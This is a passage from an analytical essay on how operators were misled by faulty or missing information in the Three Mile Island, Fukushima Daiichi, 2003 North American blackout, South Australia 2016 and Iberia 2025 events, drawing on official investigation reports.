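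Most later reviews have taken the middle position. *Three Mile Island* (1980), by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed eight investigations and found that most of them blamed a combination of faulty equipment, training, design and procedures. *Human and organizational factors in European nuclear safety* (Schöbel, Silla and colleagues, 2021) calls the verdict unanimous. That slightly overstates the agreement, because a list of contributing factors doesn't settle how much each one mattered. An earlier incident at another plant helps answer that question.

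### The same valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The steam generators had lost feedwater there too. Pressure in the reactor circuit fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, while the level in the pressurizer rose. The operators shut off the emergency water. After about twenty minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed the block valve. The incident had no serious consequences.

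The Davis-Besse crew, given the same readings as the crew at Three Mile Island, at first responded the same way, which is evidence against blaming the Three Mile Island accident on poor individual performance. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* is a first-hand account by Derivan, the Davis-Besse shift supervisor that night. All five licensed operators involved accepted the decision to stop the emergency water. According to Derivan, Babcock & Wilcox put so much stress on not letting the system go solid (fill completely with water) that an operator who broke this rule would fail the company's certification exam.

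Two crews at separate plants made the same choice, and both had learned the rule from the same company, which is strong evidence against blaming the Three Mile Island crew for the first mistake.

Shared training can't explain why one crew closed the block valve after 20 minutes and the other after 142. The false light is an obvious possible explanation, but two cases are too few to isolate its effect. The President's Commission held that the operators relied on the light and therefore did not heed the other signs. Malone and colleagues add that operators tend to interpret readings by what the plant has been doing lately, and that people who came fresh to the problem made several of the important diagnoses. The two events also differed in other ways, including who was in the room and how many other things had gone wrong.

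The Three Mile Island crew made two separate errors. They cut the emergency water because of the pressurizer level, and they left the relief valve open for more than two hours. An accurate valve light would probably not have prevented the first error, since the Davis-Besse crew made the same decision on the same reading. But it would have given the Three Mile Island crew good reason to close the block valve early. The core stayed covered for well over an hour, so closing the block valve in the first twenty minutes would probably have made the first error harmless.

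The Davis-Besse reactor was also running at only 9 percent of full power, against 97 percent at Three Mile Island, so its core gave off much less heat after shutdown. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core. The engineer asked for clear instructions to operators, but no new instructions followed.

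An NRC official also pointed out in January 1978 that such an operator error was likely. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with the company's reactors before the accident, but it had not told its customers. The Three Mile Island operators' process model was wrong partly because knowledge held by engineers elsewhere had never reached them, and a better control panel could not have provided it.

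Derivan takes this argument furthest. He thinks the root cause was that Babcock & Wilcox did not understand how its own reactor would respond to a leak from the top of the pressurizer, and so taught a rule that was wrong for such a leak. He cites a company memo from November 1977, which is good evidence for this part of his argument. Its author defended the Davis-Besse operators' response as correct by their training and assumed that pressure and level would fall together in a leak.

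He also believes that the official investigators understood this and left it out, partly to avoid taking sides in a lawsuit between the plant's owner and the supplier, but he offers no document to support that. The President's Commission did write that the lack of understanding behind the operators' mistake existed within the NRC, the utility and its suppliers, so the omission is smaller than he suggests. He had made the same decision himself, which gives him a personal stake in the question but also lets him describe how the decision looked from the control room.

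Three Mile Island is therefore a clear example of false status and a less decisive one of alarm overload. The misleading pressurizer level doesn't fit any of the five types, because the gauge was accurate and the plant had no instrument to measure the missing fact, the amount of water in the core. Engineers would call this a problem of observability, which is how well a system's state can be worked out from the available measurements. It still counts as a human-machine communication failure because the operators lacked information they needed, but rearranging the panel could not have fixed it.

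### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Nuclear accidents can also arise when operators misjudge what their equipment will do. Schöbel and colleagues describe how the operators at Chernobyl in 1986 brought an unstable reactor into a dangerous state because they did not understand its behaviour, then set off the explosion when they tried to shut it down. At Fukushima Daiichi, the equipment's automatic response was part of the problem, and most of the instruments that could have revealed that response had no power.

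Three official accounts cover the Fukushima Daiichi accident: the reports of the Japanese government's Investigation Committee (2011 and 2012), that of an independent commission set up by the National Diet, Japan's parliament (2012), and the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the reactors shut down automatically. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers to remove the remaining heat. In each, steam from the reactor condenses in tubes inside a tank of water, and the condensed water runs back to the reactor by gravity. The system needs no pump, but its valves have to be open.

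The condensers started automatically within minutes. The operators stopped them because the reactor was cooling faster than the rules allowed, then controlled the pressure by opening and closing a valve on one of them. They had just closed that valve when the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment, about fifty minutes after the earthquake. Unit 1 lost both AC and battery power. The panel lights went out, and the operators could no longer tell which valves were open.

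The loss of power also triggered a safety feature in the condensers. When the circuit that detected broken pipes lost its own power, it sent the signal to close the valves. Designers had chosen this as the safe response to a fault because it would stop a leak. In this accident, the signal cut off the condensers, which needed no electricity, when every other means of cooling was unavailable. How far the valves inside the reactor containment moved depended on which power supply failed first. The Investigation Committee concluded that the condensers provided almost no cooling after the tsunami.

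The staff in the plant's emergency centre, in a separate building, went on believing for hours that a condenser was working. Several pieces of evidence might have corrected them:

1. Late that afternoon a water-level reading came back for a short time and showed the level falling. Staff calculated that it would reach the top of the fuel in about an hour, which did not fit with a working condenser.
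2. Someone saw a little steam coming from the condenser's vent. A working condenser gives off a great deal of it, but none of the operators on shift had ever seen one in use.
3. At about 6:18 p.m. some battery power returned, and lights showed that valves were closed. The operators opened them, saw steam that soon stopped, and closed one again a few minutes later, fearing that the tank had run dry. The emergency centre did not learn that the condenser was off.
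4. At about 9:20 p.m. a reconnected gauge put the water about 20 centimetres above the fuel. It was wrong. Such a gauge compares the water in the reactor with a reference column of water beside it, and the heat had probably boiled part of that column away, which makes the reading too high.

The plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, concluded only towards midnight, when a gauge showed very high pressure in the containment, that the condenser was probably not working. Later calculations suggest that the core had been melting for several hours by then. A hydrogen explosion destroyed the upper part of the building the next afternoon.

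The valves' closing was a case of unknown automatic behaviour. The reconnected water gauge gave a false status, which had worse consequences than a blank dial would have had because it supported the belief that the fuel was safe. The dark panels don't count as a silent loss, since everyone could see that they were dark. The failure to tell the emergency centre that the operators had closed the valve again was a communication failure between people, although it would have mattered less if both places had had working instruments.

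The effect of these failures on the outcome is less clear. If staff had known at 4 p.m. that nothing was cooling the reactor, they would have had good reason to hurry to lower the pressure and pump in water with fire engines. But they might still have failed, because the core probably began to emerge from the water within about three hours of the tsunami, and the crew was working in the dark, with debris outside and no power for the valves. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators could have saved the core at any time in the first hour by closing one valve from the control room.

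The official accounts also differ on whether the earthquake damaged the plant before the tsunami arrived. The Diet's commission did not rule out that it had damaged pipes in Unit 1 and caused a small leak, while the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign that the shaking had harmed the main safety equipment. All three accounts criticised the preparations. The operators had little training with the condensers and none for losing all power and nearly all instruments together. The Diet's commission called the disaster man-made and mainly blamed the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, and its regulators, who had known of the tsunami risk and had not acted on it. A better indication of the valve positions would have helped the operators that night, but it would not have prevented the flooding of the electrical rooms.

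## The 2003 North American blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio left about 50 million people without electricity in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The record of telephone calls comes from *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the Task Force's November 2003 interim report.

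The operators in Ohio took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine, but their alarm system had stopped working. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, operators instead relied on a misleading light or gauge.

### The afternoon at FirstEnergy

FirstEnergy, an electricity company, ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Demand that day was high but not a record, and the company was importing about a fifth of its power. It relied more heavily on imports after 13:31, when a 597-megawatt generator called Eastlake 5 shut down. According to the Task Force's simulations, at 15:05 the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures.

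The last valid alarm reached the control room at 14:14.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Nothing unusual | The alarm program stops |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, trips and recloses | No alarm |
| 14:41 | | The server running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | | The backup fails, and computer staff receive an automatic page |
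| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rating | No alarm |
| 15:08 | | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips at 88% of its rating | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good at 93% of its emergency rating | No alarm |
| 15:42 | Smaller lines are tripping | A controller tells computer staff that the screens are not updating |
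| 15:45 | More smaller lines trip | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the cascade begins | |

All four lines ran at 345 kilovolts. Harding–Chamberlin, Hanna–Juniper and Star–South Canton failed because trees had grown into the space beneath them, and none was above its emergency rating at the time. Each loss moved power onto the remaining lines. When Hanna–Juniper tripped, the load on Star–South Canton jumped from 82 to 120 percent of its normal rating. Much of the power then shifted to the 138-kilovolt network, where sixteen lines eventually failed.

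The Sammis–Star line disconnected even though it had not touched anything. Its relay calculated the ratio of voltage to current, and the low voltage and heavy current on the overloaded line resembled a short circuit. Power surged along other routes, and relays there reacted in the same way. By 16:13, 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The Task Force concluded that nobody could have stopped the cascade by hand once it had started. There was too little time by then, but FirstEnergy's operators had had an hour before the cascade in which they could have acted.

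### Why the alarms stopped without notice

The alarm program was part of the XA/21, an energy management system made by GE Energy. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* describes how the company's engineers found the fault. Two processes shared a block of data that only one of them should have been able to write to at a time. A coding error let both write at once if they reached it within milliseconds of each other. This is called a race condition, because the result depends on timing. On 14 August both processes wrote at the same time and corrupted the data, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop, where it kept running but produced no alarms.

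The engineers took about eight weeks to find the error, and reproduced it only after deliberately slowing the software down while feeding it alarms. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, pointed out that the system had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault, and doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed software makers for neglecting a large body of research on building reliable systems. Neumann may be right about the industry, but FirstEnergy's bigger weakness was that it had no way to detect that the program had failed.

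Unprocessed readings built up while the alarm program was stalled and probably helped to bring down the main server. The system then moved every program to the backup server, as designed. This would have protected against a hardware fault, but the alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. After the restart at 15:08, the diagnostics confirmed that all the expected processes were running, including the alarm program, which was still not working.

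A stalled alarm program adds nothing to the screen even when the grid changes, so its alarm list looks just like that of a working program when nothing on the grid is changing. Operators need a separate check to tell the two apart, and FirstEnergy had none.

A long silence from an alarm system is some evidence that it has failed. According to NERC's own final report, published in July 2004, scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in the ninety minutes or so before the operators became suspicious. If the usual number was 40, or one every two and a quarter minutes, and alarms arrived independently, half an hour without any would occur by chance only about once in two and a half years. A timer set to half an hour would have warned the operators at 14:44, 21 minutes before they lost the Harding–Chamberlin line. Real alarms come in bursts and thin out at night, so the timer would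 give more false warnings than this, but probably not so many that operators would ignore it.

The rest of the system still collected correct readings for most of the afternoon and sent them to neighbouring control rooms. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the open lines by checking their own screens one at a time, but they had no reason to do so, and they had no wall map of the whole grid on which they might have noticed an open line. While both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed within three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Pen charts in the control room kept scrolling but showed a false status, drawing a flat line at the last valid reading, and investigators found no sign that anyone had noticed.

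The alarm program failed silently. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but investigators could not establish whether he wrote it then or added it later. If he wrote it then, he knew and did not tell the others. The computer staff knew from 14:54 that both servers were down but did not tell the operators, a serious failure of communication between people. A telephone call at 14:54 would have alerted the operators 11 minutes before the first of the three lines was lost.

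It would not have covered the whole period, though, because NERC noted that even the computer staff had no way of knowing about the alarm failure during its first 40 minutes. After the restart, the computer staff did not check with the operators that alarms were arriving again.

### The telephone calls

People outside the control room could see some of what was happening. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility that owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line, called at 14:32 to ask about the line's brief trip five minutes earlier. The FirstEnergy operator had seen no sign of it. His colleagues discussed the call at 14:51 and were concerned, but found no evidence on their screens and dropped the matter.

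AEP called again at 15:19, now with confirmation from a relay at its substation. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed, and its operator replied that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem. This led AEP staff, a minute later, to dismiss their own correct record as a "fluke".

From about 15:35 the calls came quickly:

- Operators at the Mansfield power plant and a FirstEnergy control centre in Pennsylvania reported disturbances.
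- An operator at the Perry nuclear plant, on Lake Erie, described a voltage spike and said, "I know something ain't right." He called again at 15:42 and at 15:46, when he warned, "We ain't going to be here much longer."
- At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line touch a tree, but gave the name of the wrong line. The operator checked that line and saw power flowing through it.
- PJM, the grid operator to the east, called at 15:56 to report that Sammis–Star was over its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm it.

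The dispute over Sammis–Star may have arisen because FirstEnergy had set the line's emergency limit at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while PJM and AEP used 1,076. A load of 1,200 would have exceeded PJM's limit but not FirstEnergy's. The investigators could not find out when or why the figures had diverged.

By about 15:40 FirstEnergy's operators suspected a fault but thought it was outside their own system. One suggested it was "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." At 15:56 someone in the control room still thought that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

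An operator who believed the alarms worked could reasonably doubt a single caller, since a real trip should have set off an alarm. Each further caller made that doubt harder to justify, but different people were answering the phones. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those who handled the lines, and they all kept separate handwritten logs. The Task Force called this lack of shared information the most critical factor delaying the operators' understanding. NERC disagreed, and classed poor communication in the control room as a contributing factor whose absence would not have prevented the blackout.

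The timing supports the Task Force's account. Between 14:19 and 14:36, control room staff heard that several remote terminals had failed, that totals on the screens were not updating, and that AEP had seen a trip that had produced no alarm. Each report was minor, but a person who had heard them all would have had good reason to test the alarm system almost half an hour before the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped. Some FirstEnergy staff knew from experience that the alarms could fail, and one former operator told investigators that the failure had not surprised him.

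### MISO's view of the same grid

FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 control areas and was still developing its state estimator and contingency analysis.

At 12:15 MISO's state estimator produced a poor solution because its model showed an Indiana line as in service when it was out. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the model and obtained a good solution, but he forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40. By then Stuart–Atlanta, a line in southern Ohio that was also missing from the automatic updates, had tripped, so the program could not match its model to the measured flows. At 15:09 an engineer suspected that Stuart–Atlanta was out, but an operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. About twenty minutes later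 they telephoned PJM and learned that it was out. The state estimator and contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, the same minute that Star–South Canton tripped for good.

Stuart–Atlanta had almost no electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It mattered only because it kept MISO's software from finding a solution.

MISO also received live data from the lines that failed, including a signal that circuit breakers had opened when Harding–Chamberlin tripped. But its software was not yet set up to identify which line those breakers belonged to, so staff had to look that up themselves. They also could not click on an alarm to see its details. They missed the signals and discovered that Harding–Chamberlin had tripped only that evening, when they went through the log.

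A third tool monitored selected groups of important lines. It took its list of outages from a shared industry database that companies did not have to update immediately, so it treated Harding–Chamberlin as still in service. According to NERC, with live data it would have shown by 15:10 that losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line into Cleveland. MISO did not telephone FirstEnergy to warn about the effects of losing Hanna–Juniper until 15:36, four minutes after that line had failed.

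The state estimator's failure went unnoticed until 14:40, after which staff knew about it. The outage list showed a false status. The breaker signals are harder to classify because they were accurate and on time but arrived in a form that staff could not readily use. There may also have been some alarm overload. The Task Force describes MISO's contingency analysis as effectively out of service all afternoon, but also records that it listed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them at FirstEnergy, and does not reconcile the two statements. If the list existed, it was too long to be much of a warning.

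### Trees, voltage and the control room

The interim report listed three groups of causes: FirstEnergy's operators did not know the state of their grid, the company had not controlled tree growth near its power lines, and the reliability coordinators gave too little help. The final report added a fourth group and listed it first. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not studied how vulnerable the Cleveland–Akron area was to falling voltage, and the company operated its grid with voltage limits that were too lax.

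NERC kept to the original three causes. It agreed that voltages around Cleveland were dangerously low, but noted that a voltage collapse had not started the blackout and listed the voltage problem as a separate deficiency. The Task Force also blamed NERC's ambiguous standards, so NERC was not a neutral party. Those standards were voluntary at the time, and Congress made them mandatory two years later.

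NERC argued that each of the nine specific causes it listed within these groups was necessary for the blackout, and that together they were sufficient. It is doubtful that at least one of them was necessary, the lack of a procedure for PJM and MISO to deal with problems near their shared boundary. NERC's example is that PJM was aware of a possible overload on Sammis–Star from 15:48, but the Task Force had written in its interim report that by 15:46 it might already have been too late.

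The case for blaming the trees is much stronger. Three major lines tripped within 36 minutes under loads they should have been able to carry. The weather was calm, and tree contacts had caused no sustained outage on any of them since at least the start of 2001. NERC judged it extremely unlikely that three unrelated failures would occur in so short a time. Properly clearing the lines would have prevented this sequence whatever the operators knew. However, FirstEnergy's tree-cutting was about average for the industry, and a crew was working three spans from the tree that tripped the Hanna–Juniper line.

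But the N-1 rule requires operators to be prepared to lose a line, whatever the cause. After 15:05 the grid no longer met the rule, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to restore a safe state. Its operators did not know this, so they did nothing. NERC also warned that keeping the lines clear of trees would not have removed other dangers. Losing the Perry nuclear plant that afternoon, for example, could have caused a voltage collapse.

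FirstEnergy also had a contingency analysis program that could have identified the danger, but it had given trouble in automatic operation since 1995, so operators were supposed to run it by hand when they had doubts. The investigators found no sign that anyone had consulted it that afternoon. The operators knew the program was unreliable and had stopped depending on it, which left them more dependent on the alarms.

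### What the operators could have done

If the operators had known about the alarm failure, they could have found the open line on their other displays shortly after 15:05, warned MISO, and taken the calls from AEP seriously. NERC thought they might also have tried to switch Harding–Chamberlin back on after losing the other lines. The Task Force doubted that this would have worked, since a tree had already short-circuited the line.

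The remaining option was load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Rearranging the output of power plants would not have been enough. The Task Force modelled three sizes of cut in the Cleveland–Akron area:

| Load cut | Deadline | Voltage at the Star substation, % of normal | Load on the threatened line, % of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
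| 500 MW | Before 15:41 | From 91.7 to 95.6 | Star–South Canton, from 91 to 87 |
| 1,000 MW | Before 15:41 | From 91.7 to 96.6 | Star–South Canton, from 91 to 81 |
| 1,500 MW | Before 16:05:57 | From 90.8 to 95.9 | Sammis–Star, from 120 to 101 |

The early cuts might not have saved Star–South Canton, which had already touched its tree. But according to the model, they would have kept Sammis–Star, whose loss started the cascade, in service. The investigators concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quotes Alison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the federal energy regulator, as saying the event would then have been "a local Ohio problem".

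The interim report was less confident. It estimated that the necessary cut in load was 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts by about 15:46 and was rising fast. Even the lower figure was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load. The company had no automatic scheme for shedding load when voltage fell, and few of the switches that cut off customers could be operated from the control room, so it had to send people out to operate the rest. The operators began to understand their position at 15:45, which left them 20 minutes. A working alarm at 15:05 would have given them an hour, and a smaller cut would have been enough.

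More time would have helped only if the operators had used it to cut off customers, and there are reasons to doubt that they would have. After 15:45 they knew they were in serious trouble, but they neither declared an emergency nor cut off any customers. That isn't a fair test of what they would have done at 15:05, because by then their screens were slow again while computer staff tried another restart, and they still misjudged where the fault was.

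AEP and PJM are a better comparison because their alarms worked. They saw the overload on the Star–South Canton line at 15:35 and began arranging to cut 350 megawatts of scheduled power sales between companies. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to have any effect. This one was so much larger than normal that staff stopped to check the figure, and the line tripped while they were discussing it. Later analysis found that the cut would hardly have reduced the overload, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. Only FirstEnergy could have relieved it quickly, by disconnecting some of those customers. Its operators had never been through a major disturbance or practised for one on a simulator.

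## Blackouts in which operators did not know how automatic equipment would behave

In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators lost the program that should have warned them, though checking other displays would have helped. Three later blackouts, in South Australia in 2016 and in Chile and on the Iberian Peninsula in 2025, began while the control rooms' tools were mostly working. The operators lacked information about automatic equipment that other companies owned, such as how many disturbances a wind turbine would tolerate before it stopped, and they could not have found it on any display.

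### South Australia, 28 September 2016

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid that links South Australia with the eastern states. On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, before the blackout, South Australia was using 1,826 megawatts. Wind farms supplied 883, gas plants 330, and two links from Victoria the remaining 613. Most of the imports came over the larger link, the Heywood Interconnector. Tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 kilometres an hour then struck three high-voltage lines. According to AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the grid suffered six voltage dips in under 90 seconds.

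A short circuit pulls down the voltage over a wide area until relays disconnect the faulty line, which here took about a tenth of a second. Grid rules require generators to "ride through" such dips, because otherwise one damaged line could take many power plants off the grid. To do this, a wind turbine's software suspends ordinary control when the voltage at the turbine's terminals falls below 80 to 90 percent of normal, supports the grid voltage, and then restores the turbine's output. One turbine model in the state can withstand a fall to 5 percent of normal voltage for 0.3 seconds. None of the six dips exceeded what the turbines could withstand.

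But the software on most of the turbines also counted the dips. Each ride-through strains the tower and drive train and heats resistors that need time to cool, so the manufacturers had limited how many could occur in a given period. Once the dips exceeded that limit, the turbine disconnected or stopped producing power.

| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | Response | Fall in output, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
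| Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff, Clements Gap | 2 | Most turbines disconnected after the third dip | 198 |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | Stopped after the sixth dip | 194 |
| Mt Millar | No set limit | Fell to zero at each dip and recovered slowly | 65 |
| Waterloo, Canunda, Lake Bonney | 10, where known | Stayed connected | 42, briefly |

The first three groups lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. Turbines that stopped because the wind was too strong accounted for about 35 megawatts of that, and the dip counters caused most of the rest.

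AEMO had prepared for the sudden loss of 260 megawatts within the state, after which the interconnector would stay stable and operators would have half an hour to bring its flow back within limits. Based on the figures in the table, the farms that allowed two dips cut their output by about 200 megawatts, which was within the margin. About six seconds later, the other farms cut roughly 260 more. The grid could probably have survived either loss alone, but the N-1 rule depends on operators having time to recover between losses.

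Extra power from Victoria automatically made up the shortfall, raising the flow over the Heywood Interconnector to about 890 megawatts. The more power a long line carries, the further the voltage wave at the receiving end lags behind the wave at the sending end. Beyond a lag of about 90 degrees, trying to send more power lowers the voltage, and the two grids fall out of step. A relay detected that this was happening and disconnected the interconnector, as its designers intended.

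The state was now short of about 1,000 megawatts. An automatic scheme should have disconnected customers in stages as the grid's frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to below 49. A rough calculation shows why it could not keep up. The frequency falls at a rate of

(shortfall × normal frequency) / (2 × energy stored in the spinning generators).

The gas plants' rotating machinery stored about 3,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, so a 1,000-megawatt shortfall would make the frequency fall by about 8 hertz per second. It would then take about a quarter of a second to drop from 49 to 47 hertz, below which generators need not stay connected. The load-shedding scheme's relays and breakers needed between 0.15 and 0.25 seconds to act. At 16:18:16, seven seconds after the first wind farms cut their output, 850,000 customers had no electricity. AEMO doubted that even a faster scheme would have prevented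 the blackout, because the remaining demand might still have exceeded what the remaining generators could supply.

### How the counters stayed hidden

AEMO did not know about the counters, because no step in its process for checking new generators covered them.

1. The owner of a new wind farm gives AEMO a computer model of it. The models of these wind farms left out the counters.
2. AEMO uses the model to simulate faults, typically those that pull the voltage lowest and last longest. Even a simulation of many faults in a row would have shown the turbines carrying on, because the counter was not in the model.
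3. After the wind farm opens, engineers compare its response to real faults with the simulated response. They seldom test a farm directly, since that would mean deliberately short-circuiting the grid. Nobody had reported trouble with repeated dips to AEMO, so the records agreed with the model.

AEMO's operators had correct readings of the turbines' output but a wrong understanding of the turbines' automatic behaviour. The blackout left too little time for anyone to act, but the operators could have used information about this behaviour at any point in the preceding months.

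AEMO's later actions are good evidence that its operators would have used information about the counters, which limited how many voltage dips a wind farm would ride through. From 3 October 2016, once it understood the counters, AEMO treated the loss of several wind farms together as something the grid had to be able to survive, and capped their output until the owners changed the settings. The owners had advised AEMO that the limits could be raised to some extent without harming the turbines or shortening their working lives. They raised them from two dips to at least six at some farms and from five to twenty at others. On 3 March 2017, three severe faults hit the grid within two seconds, and the farms that had previously allowed only two dips stayed connected.

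AEMO also simulated the day of the blackout without the output that wind turbines lost because of repeated voltage dips. In the simulation, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria, even when AEMO removed another 200 megawatts to represent turbines stopping in high winds. AEMO could not rule out that some later event would have blacked out the state, but it knew of no damage that would have done so.

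It is less certain that knowing about the counters alone would have led AEMO to protect the grid that morning. AEMO expected gusts of up to 120 kilometres an hour, and nobody had forecast tornadoes. It relied on the company that owned the lines to warn it if they might not withstand the wind, and the company raised no concern. An operator who expected few faults might have left the wind farms alone. But an ordinary storm could exceed a limit of two dips in two minutes, so AEMO would probably have asked for a higher limit long before that day.

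The manufacturers' engineers knew about the counters and did not tell AEMO, so this was partly a failure between people. People had also failed to pass on information after the incident at Davis-Besse. But a control room learns about the logic of distant equipment mainly through models and data sheets, and when those are incomplete the operators cannot predict what the equipment will do.

The companies and the authorities disagreed about who should have fixed the problem. AGL, which operated some of the wind farms, said its turbines had performed as designed and had met the performance standards and their licence conditions. AEMO's findings partly support this, because no specific requirement in the standards would have prevented the loss of output. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Black System Event Compliance Report* found that AEMO had not breached its core duties but had failed to take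 all reasonable steps to keep itself informed of abnormal conditions before the blackout.

The problem extends beyond wind power. In March 2017 the state's treasurer read parliament a statement by AEMO's head, Dr Marxsen (South Australian Hansard, 2017). It compared the blackout with disturbances in 2003 and 2004 that involved coal and gas plants, and with the near miss of 3 March 2017, which involved gas generators. Marxsen said the common element was that generators failed to ride through voltage disturbances "because of complex software control systems". The treasurer was defending the government's energy plan and had a reason to choose this passage, but the statement came from the grid's operator.

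### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators, regulators and regional coordination centres, led by two experts from countries the blackout had not affected. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the event as the first blackout in Europe caused by excessively high voltage.

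Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid's electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy to customers. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to the grid for this purpose.

The voltage in Spain had been varying noticeably since 10:30. Around midday, power also oscillated between distant regions of the grid. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with an agreed procedure, which also lightened the load on the lines and so raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had earlier disconnected shunt reactors because the voltage was low during the oscillations, and had not reconnected all of them.

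| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators in Granada disconnect, 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

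The grid lost 2,010 megawatts in twenty seconds as generators disconnected. They had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose each time some of them disconnected, and the higher voltage caused others to disconnect. The automatic schemes that cut off customers operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. They respond to a shortage of power, and cutting off customers does not lower a voltage that is too high and can raise it further, because it reduces the load on the lines.

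### Missing facts and missing voltage control

The ENTSO-E panel found no single cause. Its factors included missing information, a shortage of time and a lack of equipment or rules to control the voltage, and some belong under more than one of these headings:

| Factor | What was missing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Many generators' protection settings diverged from requirements or did not suit the grid's needs | Information | Operators could not rely on plants to stay connected up to the expected voltage |
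| Units smaller than 1 MW, such as household solar panels, disconnected | Information | The panel had to estimate how much generation the grid lost this way |
| The collapse took 24 seconds from the first trip | Time | No operator could diagnose the problem and respond |
| Operators switched shunt reactors by hand | Time and control | About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and the rest could not follow in time |
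| Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor | Control | They absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage |
| Some conventional plants did not absorb as much reactive power as required | Control | The rules set no requirement for fast response and no financial penalty |
| Spain let the 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal | Control | Little margin remained before generators would disconnect |

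The protection settings in Spain are the closest parallel with South Australia, because in both cases the operators were wrong about when other companies' equipment would disconnect. But some of the Spanish settings broke existing requirements, while the Australian standards did not cover the counters. The panel's briefing does not include how much of the 2,010 megawatts disconnected earlier than the rules allowed, so the effect of the wrong settings is hard to measure.

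The small units are a different problem. A grid control room usually has no reading for a household's solar panels. When the panels stop, the house draws its power from the grid instead, which looks to the operators like an increase in demand. On 28 April the flow from the high-voltage grid to the local networks did increase, partly because panels had disconnected and partly because ordinary appliances draw more power at a higher voltage. The operators could not have separated the two effects in the time they had. One inverter company reported that its units had tripped. (An inverter converts a solar panel's output to alternating current.)

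Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the investigating panel could not fully reconstruct the oscillations because the grid had too few phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed readings many times a second.

Better information alone would probably not have prevented the blackout. With accurate settings, the operators could have worked out that the grid was closer to a cascade than the voltage limit suggested, and they could have connected more reactors earlier in the day, during two hours of unusual voltages. But wind and solar plants would still not have responded to the voltage, conventional plants would still have responded poorly, and reactors would still have taken time to switch. The panel gave most weight to these problems. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel called the grid's inability to control high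 voltage a "key" factor, and Enlit, an energy industry publisher, notes that most of the detail on root causes concerns voltage control.

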